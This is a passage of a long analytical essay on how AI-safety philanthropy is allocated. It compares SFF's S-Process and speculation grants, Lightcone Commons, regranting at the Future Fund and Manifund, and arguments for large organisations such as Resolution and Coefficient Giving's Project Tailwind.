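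In 2025 most speculation grants were small, though the final grants were not. Of the 88 grants on SFF's list, 82 had begun with a speculation grant. The median speculation grant was $40,000, and 65 of the 82 were for $150,000 or less. In seven cases the Speculators had already given more than the evaluators later recommended, by a total of $590,000. The Secure AI Project, for example, had received $520,000, but the evaluators recommended $383,000.

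An excess of $590,000 on $7.67 million is small, but the list leaves out projects that received a speculation grant and then no recommendation, which are the mistakes one would most want to count. The list also isn't good evidence that small grants start projects. The RAND Corporation's technology and security centre had $490,000 in speculation grants before the evaluators recommended about $1 million, but RAND didn't need SFF to get started.

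### Lightcone Commons

*Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) adapts the S-Process for many funders. Each evaluator writes a funding order for projects. For example, an evaluator might fund Alpha until more money there is no better than money for Beta, then fund both until more money for either is no better than money for Gamma, and so on. Funders write the same kind of order, but theirs can include evaluators as well as projects. A funder might trust one evaluator with the first $1 million and divide anything beyond that between two others.

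Funders who want to support the same project share the cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose one has a budget of $3 million and would pay up to $100,000 for a project, while another has $1 million and would pay up to $150,000. They share the first $100,000 three to one, so the larger funder pays $75,000 and the smaller pays $25,000. The smaller funder then pays the remaining $50,000 alone. The project gets $150,000, the larger of the two offers, rather than their $250,000 sum.

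A second supporter therefore mostly saves the first one money, which goes to the next project on the first supporter's list. Donors then have less reason to wait for each other, because nobody has to pay the whole cost of a project that several of them want. Agreement also frees up money for individual favourites, as when Ben's support for Beacon let Ana give more to Atlas.

In principle, a funding order suits a project that needs a minimum amount of money better than a curve does. An evaluator could put a single $500,000 block for Tower near the top without claiming that the first dollar does any good. But funders on the platform can join, leave or change their minds, so evaluators don't know in advance how much money will follow their order, and the money could still run out halfway through the block.

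Direct grantors do the job of SFF's Speculators. A funder gives a direct grantor a budget for immediate grants, and if the grantor pays a project $10,000, the first $10,000 the next round allocates to the project goes back into that budget. Habryka encourages funders to repay part of the money when a project narrowly misses being funded, so that a reasonable gamble doesn't cost the grantor the whole sum. He expected few direct grants in the first round, but wants most successful applicants in later rounds to have some of their money within two weeks. Rounds are due every three months at first, and he hopes to make them monthly in early 2027.

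Unlike at SFF, applicants don't need a speculation grant to get full consideration, and evaluators may ignore applications outside their field and skip meetings. As in the S-Process, nobody can veto anyone else's grant. Evaluators earn 2% of the money funders direct through them, which is $400 on a $20,000 grant and $20,000 on a $1 million one. Reading the smaller application may take nearly as long, so the fee gives evaluators little reason to look hard for small projects.

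Habryka expected $15–25 million for the first round. Tallinn offered $10 million if others gave as much, Dustin Moskovitz planned to give about $5 million, and two anonymous donors planned to give at least $5 million between them. Part of the rest came from the Long-Term Future Fund's remaining money. According to Lightcone Commons, the funders had settled the round's grants by 14 November 2026.

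How much the platform widens the range of opinion depends on who evaluates. Two of the seven people Habryka named as confirmed for the first round, Mowshowitz and Nate Soares, were SFF evaluators in 2025. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, another of the seven, co-founded. Funders can bring their own evaluators, which may matter more for variety than any part of the algorithm.

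### Where SFF's money went in 2025 and 2026

SFF's 2025 results are detailed enough to show whether the process spreads money or concentrates it on organisations that several evaluators like. Six of the twelve evaluators were in the Main Track. Three were in the Freedom Track, for uses of AI that strengthen freedom and avoid concentrations of authority, and three were in the Fairness Track, for uses that help people with little power. Evaluators in every track could fund any eligible application.

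SFF had expected $2–4 million to go through each of the two special tracks. The Freedom Track's evaluators directed $13.99 million and the Fairness Track's $1.8 million, while the Main Track's directed $14.97 million. That is about $4.7 million per evaluator in the Freedom Track, $2.5 million in the Main Track and $0.6 million in the Fairness Track.

SFF's Freedom evaluators allocated $14 million, but all the applications marked for the Freedom Track together received $11.8 million from every source. At least $2.2 million of the evaluators' money therefore went to projects that had not applied to that track. Tallinn seems to have based his weighting more on confidence in the three evaluators than on support for their theme.

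Sorting the 88 grants by how many tracks contributed gives a rough measure of agreement.

| Tracks that contributed | Grants | Total | Mean grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 33 | $5.5M | $166,000 |
| Two or three | 55 | $28.9M | $525,000 |

About 84% of the money went to projects that more than one track supported, so the S-Process seems to concentrate money rather than spread it thin. It also funded many projects that only one track supported, but these grants were mostly small and made up only about 16% of the money. A single track funded 20 of the 30 grants of $150,000 or less, but only 13 of the 58 larger ones.

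A grant supported by two tracks can still get nearly all its money from one. Of MIRI's $1.6 million, $1.56 million came from the Freedom Track and $46,000 from the Main Track. Lightcone Infrastructure, SecureDNA (which screens orders for synthetic DNA) and the research organisation PIBBSS also received more than $1 million each, with roughly 95% or more from one track. One small group's enthusiasm can therefore produce a very large grant as well as a small one, and this happened with four of the eight grants above $1 million.

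These figures probably understate how much the evaluators agreed. Evaluators in a track that gave a project nothing may have liked it but found that others had already funded it. Conflicts of interest also affect the figures, because Soares was in the Main Track and presumably could not fund MIRI.

SFF also included an artificial evaluator, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, which favours agreement. It averages all the evaluators' curves, giving each person equal influence, and then makes grants as the other evaluators do. It directed $3.58 million, about a tenth of the total. Some 42% of that went to FAR AI, a research organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, and each of them got more than half of its recommended money from the Recommender. Like Beacon, they had support from many evaluators but few put them first, and they would have got much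 less if the individual evaluators had been the only ones with money to spend.

The 2025 round also helped organisations that already had donors. Applicants could ask for matching pledges, which pay out only when other people give, and the algorithm valued those applications more highly to account for the outside money. Palisade Research, for example, had $205,000 from speculation grants and was to receive its other $928,000 as matching money. A new project whose founder knows no other donors would struggle to collect such a grant. Lightcone Commons gives matching pledges no special treatment.

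SFF's next Main Round was much larger. The fund had planned to give $14–28 million across the three tracks in 2026, with Tallinn as the only funder. Moskovitz also contributed, and the total reached $63.13 million. Tallinn's $34.10 million alone exceeded the plan. According to the totals listed in *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, every Main Round since the second half of 2022 has exceeded the top of its estimate.

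SFF's grant total was 84% higher in 2026 than in 2025. The number of grants rose by 31%, from 88 to 115, and the average grant grew by about 40%, so SFF funded more grants but used most of the extra money to make them larger.

Evaluators' time did not grow with the money. Mowshowitz writes that evaluators had more than 200 applications in 2026, even after the speculation grants had filtered out others, and that SFF expects about 30 hours of work from each evaluator. That allows about nine minutes per application, before any meetings. Mowshowitz has consistently spent more time than that, sometimes several times more, and still felt short of time even though he already knew many of the applicants. He thought the process was clearly breaking down under the number of applications, but he still views it favourably overall and found the new software and AI tools very helpful.

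The S-Process can fund a project because one evaluator is excited about it, which makes it particularly vulnerable to mistakes evaluators make when they are short of time. In 2021, usually at most one evaluator investigated each organisation, and some six- and seven-figure grants had remarkably little research behind them. Time pressure also favours organisations that evaluators already know, because they can reuse an old opinion instead of spending hours investigating an unfamiliar applicant's idea.

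In 2021, funding one evaluator's favourite took little away from the others' choices, because there was more money than any single evaluator wanted to spend. Each of them, given the whole $9.6 million, would have handed back a substantial part of it, and the group came close to spending it all only by combining projects that different people liked. By 2026, Mowshowitz would have been happy to see his choices receive vastly more than the round had to give, so funding one evaluator's favourite now leaves less for projects that another considers excellent.

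## Regranting: budgets for individual experts

SFF's evaluators choose mostly among projects that have applied, while regrantors can also fund projects whose founders might never apply anywhere. Each regrantor may know of a few good funding opportunities that a central office would miss, and can act within days because no committee has to agree.

In 2023, for example, Joel Becker gave $7,200 to Robert Long, who studies whether AI systems could be conscious. The money let Long do five weeks of research instead of applying for jobs. Becker says Long wouldn't have asked for funding without him, and a central office that relies on applications can't fund people who don't apply.

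### The Future Fund's trial

The largest test of regranting so far was in 2022. The Future Fund, a philanthropy financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, invited 21 regrantors in February and had more than 100 by April. It gave them budgets between $100,000 and a few million dollars, and set aside over $100 million for a six-month trial. In its announcement, the Future Fund promised to pay regrantors according to the quality and volume of their grants. It kept the regrantors' names private. Staff screened each recommendation, mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, and usually replied within 72 hours.

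By mid-June, regrantors had made 168 grants and investments worth about $31 million, according to *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022). One regrantor had read a law student's paper on the Biological Weapons Convention and offered to fund him to work on biosecurity. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, in time for him to turn down a job at a law firm.

The staff thought they wouldn't otherwise have known about most of the projects. Regranting also took less than half as much staff time per dollar as an open call that had drawn over 1,700 applications, not counting the regrantors' own hours. But Beckstead and colleagues would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the grants, by value, without giving the regrantors' opinions much extra weight. So the regrantors seem to have been useful mainly for finding projects, and much less for backing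 ones the staff would have refused.

This was only partly a small-grants programme. Regrantors made 110 grants below $50,000, totalling about $2 million, and 11 grants of $500,000 or more, totalling $23 million. More than half of the regrantors had made no grants.

More than a hundred people were able to choose grants in the Future Fund's regranting trial, but all the money depended on FTX. The company collapsed in November 2022, soon after the trial was due to end, and the fund collapsed with it. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) later recommended $753,162 to help individual grantees with their next career steps.

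### Manifund's version

Manifund copied the model in 2023 on a much smaller scale and made its regrantors' names public. It did not pay them, partly because Chen suspected that the Future Fund's payments to regrantors had created bad incentives.

| Programme | Regrantors | Budget for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future Fund, to mid-June 2022 | over 100 | $100,000 to a few million | $31M granted |
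| Manifund 2023, large budgets | 5 | up to about $400,000 | $1.4M pool |
| Manifund 2023, small budgets | 11 | about $50,000 | $400,000 pool |
| Manifund 2025 cycle | 13 | $100,000 or more | $2.0M granted |
| Manifund 2026, smaller plan | 10–15 | $100,000 to start | $2M sought |
| Manifund 2026, larger plan | 35 | $200,000 for 15 people, $50,000 for 20 | $5M sought |

The donor behind the large budgets in 2023 chose well-known experts, most of whom were too busy to look for projects. Manifund reports in its review of the year that these five experts started five grants, while the 11 people with small budgets started 11 and supported 41. The exception was Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who made nine grants. Much of the large pool went unspent until the last weeks of December. Three regrantors then used up their budgets so quickly that Manifund ran short and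 had to reject two grants it would normally have approved.

Manifund now looks for regrantors with time, access to projects, and taste, meaning a record of spotting good people early. When it announced the 2025 programme, it suggested that regrantors would ideally spend at least five hours a month on the role, and that it helps if their ordinary work puts them in contact with possible grantees. Five hours a month is 60 hours a year, twice what SFF expects of an evaluator in a round. Manifund previously mostly avoided existing grantmakers, but it welcomes them in its 2026 list of possible regrantors because they meet projects that are too small or odd for their employers to fund.

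Regrantors in 2025 were advised to make grants of $5,000 to $50,000, and the median grant was about $6,500. Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, made 38 grants averaging less than $6,000, while Richard Ngo, an independent researcher, made three, one of them for $100,000. Neel Nanda had the largest budget, $350,000, and Becker had $200,000, according to a March 2026 copy of Manifund's page in Longterm Wiki's *Manifund Regranting Program*. Each man's recorded grants for the cycle exceed his listed budget by $100,000 or more, so both evidently received more money later. Manifund tops up the budgets of regrantors whose grants it likes.

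Before paying, Manifund's staff check that a grant is legal, that the recipient is eligible and that the project fits the charity's purpose. Manifund can veto a grant for any reason but expects to defer to the regrantor in most cases. It applies a stricter standard when regrantors advise a project or take part in it, and generally doesn't let them pay their own salaries. When a grant is urgent, the money can arrive less than a week after the regrantor recommends it.

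### The first $100,000 and the last

In its appeal for the 2026 programme, Manifund defends part-time grantmaking by claiming that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a full-time grantmaker's last $100,000. Everyone's view of the field is limited by who they know and what they understand, so a specialist may know of a few projects that are better than anything left on the full-time grantmaker's list. A programme can also add regrantors faster than a foundation can hire and train staff.

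The claim assumes that each regrantor knows of projects that neither the professional nor the other regrantors know of. Suppose each of ten regrantors knows of $100,000 worth of projects that would produce 30 units of value, and a professional's last $100,000 produces 20. If the projects are all different, the regrantors' $1 million produces 300 units, while the professional's next $1 million would produce 200 at most. But if the regrantors form five pairs, and both members of each pair know the same people and therefore the same projects, only $500,000 can go to those projects, for 150 units. The other $500,000 has to go to other projects, and if those produce less than 10 units per $100,000, the professional could do better.

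The case for many small budgets also depends on each person's good ideas running out quickly. Otherwise, a donor could give everything to the best regrantor. In *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*, Becker expects returns to fall faster within one regrantor's grants than in a central fund, because one person comes across fewer projects. He adds that this makes a regrantor's early grants look unusually strong. That is a problem for Manifund's practice of giving more money to people whose first grants went well, since they may have already funded their best ideas.

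Becker also found that his large professional network, which he had expected to be his main advantage, hardly mattered. Of the eight grants he lists from 2023, one came from asking his contacts for recommendations and one from private knowledge he already had. He suspects that his budget of about $50,000 was too small for the opportunities his contacts might have suggested, such as a talented person starting a new organisation. If he is right, a budget small enough that an expert funds only their best ideas may be too small to fund those ideas. Still, he prompted three people, including Long, to ask for money.

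### Lab employees with their own money

Manifund thinks many of its best regrantors have worked at AI companies and had good judgement but little money to spend. Anthropic's stock market listing has given some of them that money. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* describes charities preparing to expand, hoping for donations. For 2026, Manifund wants to ask AI company employees to fund part of their own regranting budgets.

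Other donors can join as self-funded regrantors if they have at least $50,000 to give that year. Manifund mostly provides them with administration. Many wealthy people hold their charitable money in donor-advised funds, accounts that usually pay only established charities. Manifund can receive that money, handle the agreements and transfers, and pass it on to an independent researcher or a new group. It can also arrange loans to companies and investments in them. If a loan is repaid or an investment pays off, the money generally goes back to the regrantor's account for more grants.

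This changes how Manifund selects regrantors. It has said that choosing who gets a budget is the most important decision it and its donors make, and that choice now depends partly on who is rich. Becker thinks three social pressures did more to sharpen his decisions than the amount of money at stake. He felt responsible for whether projects happened, he didn't want to look foolish in front of colleagues, and nobody had already approved the projects for him. So even if people take more care with their own money, publicly stated reasons should still matter when regrantors pay.

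Regranting also creates a conflict of interest. In 2023, three regrantors gave a total of $335,000 to Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception. Two of them worked at Anthropic, whose models Apollo has since tested. AI company employees with their own regranting budgets could end up funding much more of the outside work that checks their employers. Publishing regrantors' names lets readers notice the conflict, but doesn't make researchers less dependent on those regrantors for money.

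### One enthusiast can be wrong

The unilateralist's curse affects regranting as well as the S-Process, because a bad project needs only one mistaken supporter, even if everyone else rightly refuses it. At the 5% error rate used earlier, if all 13 regrantors saw a bad project, at least one would support it about half the time. If 100 regrantors saw it, at least one would almost certainly support it.

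Manifund's staff have criticised one such grant. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a regrantor, directed $200,000 to Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, to pilot a new test of advanced models. The proposal was confidential, so outsiders could hardly judge it. In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, Richardson worried that such tests give AI companies something to train against and so speed up AI development. Richardson also wondered why Epoch's existing funders weren't paying for the pilot, and would have preferred several regrantors to share the funding of such a large grant.

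Chen replied in an editor's note that a regrantor is sometimes right to put their whole budget into a single bet. Even so, Manifund gave more people smaller budgets in 2025, which limits how much money one person's mistake can waste. Manifund can also veto a harmful project, as the Future Fund could. Beckstead and colleagues saw few recommendations that looked harmful, though they admitted their caution might have blocked some good ones.

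A careful regrantor can also ask why nobody else has funded a project. When Nanda gave $60,000 to a blogging fellowship run by the magazine Asterisk, he wrote that it had slipped through gaps between funders and that he didn't think others had considered and rejected it. The danger is also smaller if regrantors have different networks, because few of them will see any one bad project. It is greatest when they all see the same proposals, and regranting is also least useful then.

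### Grants to friends and colleagues

Regrantors often fund people they know. Hubinger had mentored Jesse Hoogland before giving $100,000 towards the research that became Timaeus, an organisation that studies how neural networks develop during training. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, used $250,000 of his regranting budget for a publication his own organisation was starting. In 2023 Manifund gave $50,000 to its engineer Rachel Weinberg, who had just married Chen.

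Manifund often sees the regrantor's relationship with the recipient as the reason a grant is worthwhile. Richardson argues that donors can see that Hubinger is an expert, but only regranting lets them use what he has learned privately about other people. This argument is a good defence of the Hoogland grant but not of the Hendrycks one, because a donor who admired Hendrycks's organisation could have given to it directly. Richardson thought the money was reasonably spent but that the grant was not a good use of regranting. Hendrycks objected that the publication was only weeks old and that an earlier grant of his would have been a fairer example.

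Weinberg's budget drew complaints when Manifund announced the programme. She agreed that it looked bad and that she wasn't qualified to be a grantmaker in the usual sense. She and Chen argued that the person building the website needed to make real grants with it, and they had told their main donor in advance.

Secrecy probably makes favouritism harder to catch. *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?* (Young, 2026) relays reports that groups of friends performed for the Future Fund's regrantors, and at least one story of a regrantor funding people they found attractive. These accounts are second-hand and name nobody. Regrantors' names were kept private to avoid distorting people's behaviour, a reason Chen respects, though Chen doubts that the secrecy worked.

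Manifund's public notes reveal some conflicts of interest. Of the four regrantors who funded Lightcone Infrastructure in the 2025 cycle, two worked at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and both attached a note about their connection to Lightcone. But readers can see only who received money, so disclosure doesn't help an equally good researcher who had never met a regrantor.

### How far the choices overlap

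Critics of the first programme pointed out that most of its regrantors were from the San Francisco Bay Area. Manifund agreed and asked people elsewhere to apply. By 2025 it was listing London, Washington and China among the places it wanted to cover. Its 2026 list still includes many people Manifund already knew. Of the 34 people listed, 15 had been Manifund regrantors before, and only one appears under the heading for people with interesting networks.

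Manifund's public index of grants from the 2025 cycle shows how often regrantors chose the same projects. The table leaves out Chen, who often adds a small sum to a project that others are funding.

| Regrantors who funded the project | Projects | Total | Mean per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 58 | $0.87M | $15,000 |
| Two or more | 16 | $1.02M | $64,000 |

Most projects had one backer, but more than half of the money went to projects with several. SFF's grants follow the same pattern. When Chen is included, 25 of 88 projects had more than one backer, and they received nearly two-thirds of the money. Two of the thirteen regrantors, Nanda and Becker, together directed about 40% of the total, so the funding depended on fewer people's judgement than the number of regrantors suggests.

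Regrantors can fund the same projects without having the same knowledge. All five grants to Forethought came in February 2026, and four regrantors each gave $10,000 to Transluce, an AI research group, in March. These regrantors may have followed one another or answered the same appeal. Manifund's *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)* describes how, in 2023, several regrantors were independently keen on Apollo and three of them agreed to jointly fund a $310,000 grant. Shared enthusiasm can also cause delay. Chen recalls a game of chicken over Apollo and Timaeus, in which everyone thought the projects were obviously good and hoped someone else would fund them.

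A stricter measure counts only the money that regrantors added to a project where another regrantor gave at least as much. That was about $430,000, or 23% of the total without Chen, so the regrantors overlapped less, and spread their money more widely, than the table suggests. But more than half of that $430,000 went to Forethought and Lightcone, and SFF's evaluators had recommended far more for Lightcone than the regrantors gave it. According to Manifund's guidance, large funders should already know about any organisation that has raised over $1 million. Regrantors who add to such an organisation are using their first $100,000 much as a professional grantmaker might use the last $100,000 of a budget.

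## The case for fewer and larger teams

If regrantors often add small sums to organisations that large funders already support, donors might do better to build large teams directly. Resolution, a nonprofit launched in June 2026, makes the fullest argument for this in its founding statement. Its head, Geoffrey Irving, was previously chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute. Resolution works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and wants AI to do much of the research. The founders aimed for 40 to 80 staff within two years. By August they had nearly 30, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*.

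The founders know of no single approach that is very likely to work, so they plan to pursue several at once. They hope that, before anyone trains a superintelligence, at least one approach will give people good reason to expect that system to be safe. This could equally justify funding many small groups. Resolution gives several reasons for putting the work in one organisation, some stronger than others.

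### Getting theory into frontier models

Several nonprofits already study alignment theory, but according to Resolution none has yet changed how AI companies train their most advanced models. Doing that within two or three years would take large-scale engineering, which Resolution thinks is hard for small nonprofits. If so, returns to team size are S-shaped. Four theorists could publish good papers for years without making any real AI system safer. The first engineers to turn those papers into a training method would then add far more than a fifth theorist.

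The failure of small groups doesn't show that a large one would succeed. Resolution says that alignment has no large theory organisations, so nobody knows how one would have done. The theory may not be good enough yet, and more engineers wouldn't fix that. Irving's career gives the claim some support, because he played an important early part in establishing reinforcement learning from human feedback, today's main alignment technique, at OpenAI and DeepMind. But those companies train their own models, while Resolution plans no large training runs, so even with 80 staff it will need an AI company to adopt its methods.

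This argument is mainly about the size of an agenda. One group could work out a method and another could do the engineering. Putting both in a single organisation helps only if that makes the handover between them faster or more reliable.

### Faster exchanges between research areas

Resolution's case for a single organisation relies more on speed. If superintelligence arrives in three years, separate groups that share ideas every six months get six exchanges before then, while groups that talk every week get about 150.

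The founders' main example is their own merger. Timaeus, which joined Resolution, bases its work on a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory. Researchers might use it to decide when to intervene in training, but not what behaviour to aim for. Irving's team worked on scalable oversight, or ways to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. One method is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. Debate could help to define the right behaviour, but it is useless if practical training never reaches the safe outcome that theorists describe. Researchers might use learning theory to find out whether training reaches that outcome.

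Each group's results therefore change what the other studies next. If it takes ten exchanges of results to develop a usable method, the work takes five years when the groups exchange results every six months and ten months when they do so monthly.

Resolution also predicts that partial successes in different areas will fill each other's gaps. To see how much this could matter, suppose each research area has a 10% chance of solving the problem alone and a 40% chance of a partial success. The table compares the case where partial successes are worthless with the case where any two of them make a full solution.

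| Areas funded | Chance of a solution if partial successes are worthless | Chance if any two partial successes combine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 35% |
| 3 | 27% | 58% |
| 4 | 34% | 74% |
| 5 | 41% | 84% |

In the middle column, each new area adds a little less than the one before. In the right-hand column, the second area adds 25 percentage points, far more than the first, and the gains shrink only after that, so the returns are S-shaped even though no single area has a minimum size. The real gain would be smaller, because many pairs of partial successes can't be combined.

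Somebody still has to notice that two results fit together, but researchers can do this without sharing an employer. Two areas would have a 19% chance of a solution if nobody combined partial successes, 27% if separate groups combined them half the time, and 35% if a single organisation always combined them. Separate groups would therefore get 8 of the 16 points gained by combining results, and having one organisation would add the other 8.

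Irving's team and Timaeus had worked together before they merged, and they give that experience as a reason for merging. It also shows that separate groups can collaborate without merging. Resolution wants talented researchers to work in the same building and talk regularly, but some of its staff work remotely from London and Melbourne. A shared employer does make it easier to move someone to another team for two months.

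This argument also depends on superintelligence arriving soon. If it were 15 years away, even groups that exchanged ideas only every six months would do so 30 times before then.

### Security, engineering and AI usage

AI companies may keep their strongest models from the public for long periods, and may refuse to share them with outside researchers who lack good security. Suppose adequate security costs $3 million a year, whatever the size of the group. Ten groups with $2 million a year each could not afford it, so none could use the models. One organisation with the same $20 million total could pay for security and have $17 million left for research.

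Of Resolution's arguments, this one is most clearly about the size of an organisation, because a company has to trust whoever handles its model. Small groups might get access through a shared secure facility, but somebody would have to build and run it. Resolution hopes to share its automation tools with other groups, but doesn't know how much the security requirements will allow.

Engineering costs are easier to share. Software that runs experiments, or that checks one model's work with another company's model, costs about the same to write for five researchers as for fifty, but the team that writes it can publish it for the whole field to use. Resolution thinks that a team working in one area may notice a way automated research fails that teams in other areas have missed, but that team could also warn outsiders.

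AI usage is different again because its cost grows with the amount of work, so ten groups spending $1 million each can buy about as much as one group spending $10 million. Resolution's argument here is mostly about fundraising. It wanted $100–150 million at first and possibly ten times as much later, and expected one large organisation to raise this more easily than several small ones. It was probably right, since it got its $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving within six weeks of their first conversation. But this advantage depends on donors, who could choose to make fundraising easier for small groups.

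### Project Tailwind and larger first grants

Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026) gives a large funder's reasons for making bigger grants. Coefficient committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. In August 2026 alone, it committed $352 million. Most of the grants above $20 million it has ever made for global catastrophic risks date from 2026.

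Coefficient thinks AI could transform the world within a few years, and it wants organisations to be ready if new donors arrive. Because organisations need time to hire and plan, Coefficient expects money to do more good now than in two years. These are good reasons to spend quickly, but they don't show that research needs large teams. Coefficient also says it is limited mainly by staff time, which would make large grants attractive even if small ones did slightly more good per dollar. It doesn't think every organisation or idea should grow, though.

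Coefficient launched Project Tailwind, a call for people to found AI safety organisations, alongside that announcement. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains what founders can apply for.

| Stage | Amount | Usual period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000 to $2 million | 9–18 months | Develop an idea, build a team and test the approach |
| Seed | $2 million to $20 million | 18–36 months | Launch an organisation and expand it |
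| Scale | $20 million to $200 million or more | none given | Start with an exceptional team, or expand one with a strong record |

The smallest of these grants is above the $150,000 ceiling for a small grant, but it wouldn't pay for a large team. At the rate of the $32,000 regrant for three months' work, $200,000 would support one person for about 19 months, or two people for a little over nine. Coefficient encourages founders to pay competitive salaries, so the money might run out sooner.

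Tailwind's greater advantage over a short stipend may be that it already offers a next stage of funding. A founder whose idea goes well can apply for seed money after three months, without waiting for the first grant to run out. Most people with small grants have to find a different funder to continue.

Tailwind is therefore a form of staged funding with larger trials. In the earlier model of 100 agendas, raising the cost of a trial from $50,000 to $200,000 would increase the cost per good agenda scaled from $27.5 million to $32.5 million. But if the larger trials reduced the share of bad agendas that pass from 5% to less than about 3.4%, the funder would save money. The choice between Tailwind's approach and the Transformative AI Fund's depends mainly on how much more a funder learns from a $200,000 trial than from a $50,000 one, and nobody seems to have measured that.

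Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* calls top talent the bottleneck and argues that new institutions need founders, so Coefficient is recruiting talent scouts and paying a bounty for successful referrals. The project does not aim for fewer teams. Coefficient's earlier appeal, *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, estimated that perhaps most helpful activities had no significant project behind them. Its examples included better specifications of how models should behave, and policy work in neglected countries. Funders received few promising applications for such work. A donor can want a large team on a problem nobody is working on without wanting to merge existing teams.

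Coefficient is more cautious when people are already working on a problem. It advises would-be founders to talk to those people first, because an existing organisation may have expertise, relationships or economies of scale that a new one would lack. Founders can also ask Coefficient to fund a new team inside an existing organisation.

### Lone researchers and short grants

Some critics of small grants object more to people working alone than to the size of the grant. *There should be more AI safety orgs*, by a founder of Apollo Research, describes independent research as a temporary and not very sustainable solution for a small number of people. The founder accepts that joining an existing organisation and helping it grow is normally wiser than starting a new one. But employers and even training programmes were turning away good applicants, so the founder calls for more organisations rather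 than a few very large ones.

Short grants are a problem for researchers whose work takes years. A Survival and Flourishing Fund round takes six to eight months, so a researcher with a six-month grant who wanted money from the next round would have to apply before getting any results. A speculation grant could fill the gap, but only if a Speculator liked the project. In a team, one person can raise money while the others continue the research. If someone leaves, a colleague may be able to finish the work, which usually stops when a lone researcher takes another job.

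These are good arguments for longer grants and for teams of three or four people. They aren't strong arguments for teams of 80, because a small team can share the fundraising and continue after one person leaves.

*Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up* goes further, arguing that AI safety work is split among large AI companies, small organisations and independent researchers, and lacks both shared facilities like those of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and a common goal like sequencing the human genome. Shared facilities would probably help most groups. A common goal is harder to set. Genome researchers knew what a finished sequence would look like, but alignment researchers disagree about what would count as a solution, so somebody would have to choose one agenda for everyone and might choose badly.

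### What Resolution concedes

Resolution's founders recognise that concentrating people has drawbacks. The field already has too few experienced researchers who could help found organisations, and Resolution may make the shortage worse by hiring them. If one of its recruits would otherwise have started a group of five, the field loses a group that could have taken on four other people.

Resolution also doesn't plan to hire people who still need a lot of mentoring. It admits that this could reduce opportunities for junior researchers and that sciences have historically produced more new ideas when generations worked together. It wants to hear how the field could create something like postdoctoral positions for younger people with their own agendas, but has not promised to create any itself.

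Resolution plans to divide itself into autonomous research divisions, which it hopes will preserve the focus, strong leadership and easy coordination of a small group. The divisions' directors will have substantial control over research, culture and hiring, and will report to Irving.

This plan is hard to reconcile with the argument for faster exchanges. If the divisions work independently, Resolution will be much like several small organisations that share security, computing and a fundraiser. If they work closely enough to find every useful combination of ideas, they will spend more time coordinating and may start to think alike. The founders want both independence and close collaboration, but after only a few months they can't yet know whether they will get both.

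In June, Resolution said it might explore regranting. The grant it announced in July includes a small regranting budget, which it plans to spend on alignment research at other organisations and on shared community infrastructure. It has also promised to urge funders to support smaller organisations. The regranting may help some of them, but a small theory group that depends on it would be asking for money from an organisation that might also want to hire the group's best people.

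### Where large teams get people and ideas

Defenders of small grants can reply that large teams recruit from groups that began small. Four of Resolution's seven named founders came from Timaeus, which began with a regrant. An organisation that doesn't train beginners relies on others to do it. If donors moved all their money to organisations like that, those organisations would eventually run short of people to hire.

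How much this matters depends on when superintelligence arrives. If it arrives in three years, most people who start now will barely have become experienced researchers, so it makes more sense to concentrate the experienced ones in fewer, larger teams. If it takes ten or fifteen years, today's beginners will do much of the important work. A shorter deadline therefore strengthens Resolution's argument by making fast exchanges more valuable and training less valuable.

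Large funders also make few very small grants. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, which introduces a public database of projects that need money, adds that these funders are best suited to funding repeat grantees and people they already know. Outsiders can't tell whether a small project has all the money it needs or will close without another $30,000.

The other risk is that research becomes too uniform. Resolution stayed independent of the AI companies partly because it thinks most of their safety research has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely empirical. Even researchers who join a company to do something different can find it hard to resist urgent work on current systems. Resolution worries that its own research could narrow in the same way, and hopes to prevent this by making a varied portfolio part of its culture from the start and by supporting independent groups.

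In the table of research areas, the chance of a solution was 84% with five areas and every combination caught. If a single organisation caught every combination but gradually narrowed its work to two areas, the chance would fall to 35%. Five separate groups that never combined anything would do better, at 41%. A large organisation therefore has to keep most of its variety for its better communication to be worth having.

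Concentrated funding could also narrow the field. Coefficient is Resolution's only initial funder. Manifund estimated in November 2026 that Coefficient would give about $1 billion that year, a little over half of the roughly $1.85 billion it expected from all the funders it tracks. That total counts some money twice. BlueDot, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund together accounted for about $23 million, or just over 1%. Moving that money to large teams would barely help them, but it would remove several groups that might fund work Coefficient had turned down.

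In *More centralisation*, a discussion among effective altruists after FTX collapsed, one participant saw clear benefits in centralising but warned that when many projects share one legal entity, a serious mistake at the top can bring them all down. Larger organisations also tend to be slower and more cautious. Small ones can take bolder risks, which the participant thought was both good and bad.

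For now, not all alignment theory is moving into one organisation. In August 2026 a group that includes cryptographers announced RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence. They want to define safety precisely and find designs whose guarantees people can analyse before a system is in use, much as cryptographers do for codes. Resolution's research areas will depend on which directors join it, so if an idea's best advocates would rather work elsewhere, they will need a funder willing to support them there.

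## Timaeus and other successes: how much credit small grants deserve

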